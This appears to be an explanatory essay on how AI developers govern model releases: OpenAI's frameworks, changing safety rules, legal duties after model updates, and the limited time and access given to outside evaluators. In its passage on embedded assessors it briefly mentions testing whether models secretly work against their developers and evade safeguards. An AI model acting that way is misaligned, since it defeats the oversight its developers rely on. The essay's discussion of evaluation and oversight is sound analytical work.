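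Expert testing helps only if a tester notices the fault. Weeks of internal testing didn't reveal the harm done by the length limit on Anthropic's coding agent. People can also judge wrongly when the tests have worked, as Anthropic did when it misjudged how much capability its users would give up for speed.

The argument against letting staff use their discretion is that they work for a company that wants to release its models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference. It released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

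None of this proves that commercial pressure caused any particular release. OpenAI doesn't mention it in either of its accounts of the GPT-4o update, and the company gave up a planned launch in September. But managers under pressure can influence a decision without openly overruling a test. They can give the testers less time, choose a baseline that is easy to beat, or decide that a drop is within the acceptable range.

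A reasonable compromise is to apply the one-way rule for unregistered evidence to people too, so that an expert could hold back a candidate that passed but nobody could promote one that failed. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches on human judgment, even when scores are good, is consistent with this rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* gives leadership more freedom, because leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation to deploy or to wait.

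### When developers change their own rules

A developer that sets its own criteria can also change them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's.

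The reason for the clause is sensible, since strict safeguards on one model do less good when people can get the same help from another. But the clause also makes a company's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor. If two companies had such a clause, each could cite the other's last reduction in safeguards to justify its own, and the standard could slip as quality does when a gate compares each version only with the one before.

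In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its rules and could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest of these on August 28, after putting new requirements in place.

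OpenAI therefore wrote the new requirements while the model was on hold pending them, and then judged whether the model met them. In a registered evaluation, a change made at that point would apply only to the next candidate. But keeping the old text would hardly have been better, because it contained no standard to apply. The best available substitute is probably to publish the change, the reason for it and what the company already knew when it made the change, which is the approach Li took with his amended test.

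Other companies can reach different conclusions from their own evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the same month, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But each was judging its own safety, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

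### What the law requires when a model changes

Some of these commitments now have legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that could pose systemic risks. When it published the framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the basis for practices that go beyond the law.

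The company's account of what happens after a change looks like this:

| Event | What OpenAI says it will do |
|---|---|
| More training materially changes a model's abilities, new uses materially raise the risk, or a serious incident occurs | Under the EU rules, assess the risks again and update the model's safety report if the grounds for accepting them no longer hold |
| Six months pass | Decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update |
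| It releases an updated model | It may run lighter tests to see whether it needs more safeguards or a new report |
| It makes a material change to the framework | Publish the change and the reason for it within 30 days |

The six-month review has exceptions. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception seems to measure change from the last report rather than from the last version of the model, so small changes can add up until they count as material, which gives some protection against slow drift.

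The rules deal with extreme harm. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its risk categories are cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over a model. An update that made a coding agent worse at fixing bugs would trigger no duties under these rules unless it also raised one of those risks. The GPT-4o update might not have triggered any either, because the manipulation category mainly covers organised influence campaigns.

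OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This record resembles the prediction that some harness gates require before a change, and it is useful because it gives the company something definite to check after an update.

OpenAI's framework describes no step at which a regulator approves the tests before an update, as the FDA can for medical software. The company's advisory group, executives and several senior managers may propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process. The boards responsible for oversight in the United States and Ireland see material changes. The public may learn of these changes up to 30 days after they take effect, which could be too late to influence a release.

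### How much outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could check whether a company applied its criteria honestly, but so far they have had little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before the release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but it then got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

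Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this will change only if the law requires outside evaluations and sets how thorough they must be, because the companies have all the bargaining power. The EU's AI Act recommends such evaluations for large developers but doesn't require them, according to NPR.

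The evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with the companies' employees. METR also first proposed the kind of scaling policy that OpenAI's framework draws on, so it has helped shape the rules as well as test the models.

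Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will usually have crossed paths. Commercial ties are easier to avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

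Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's arrangement. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss |
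| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Depending on the project, assessors can see unfinished versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and it has published the four claims it will test, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Publishing the claims before testing them makes it harder for either side to redefine success later. But OpenAI describes the assessors' role as investigating and reporting, not approving releases.

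In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has limited its conclusions.

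Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

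The restrictions on assessors' conversations may matter more than those on their access to data. Before the GPT-4o release, the offline scores and the user trial both looked good, but the warning came from testers who felt something was slightly off. An assessor who had seen every score but couldn't talk freely to those testers might well have agreed that the update was ready.
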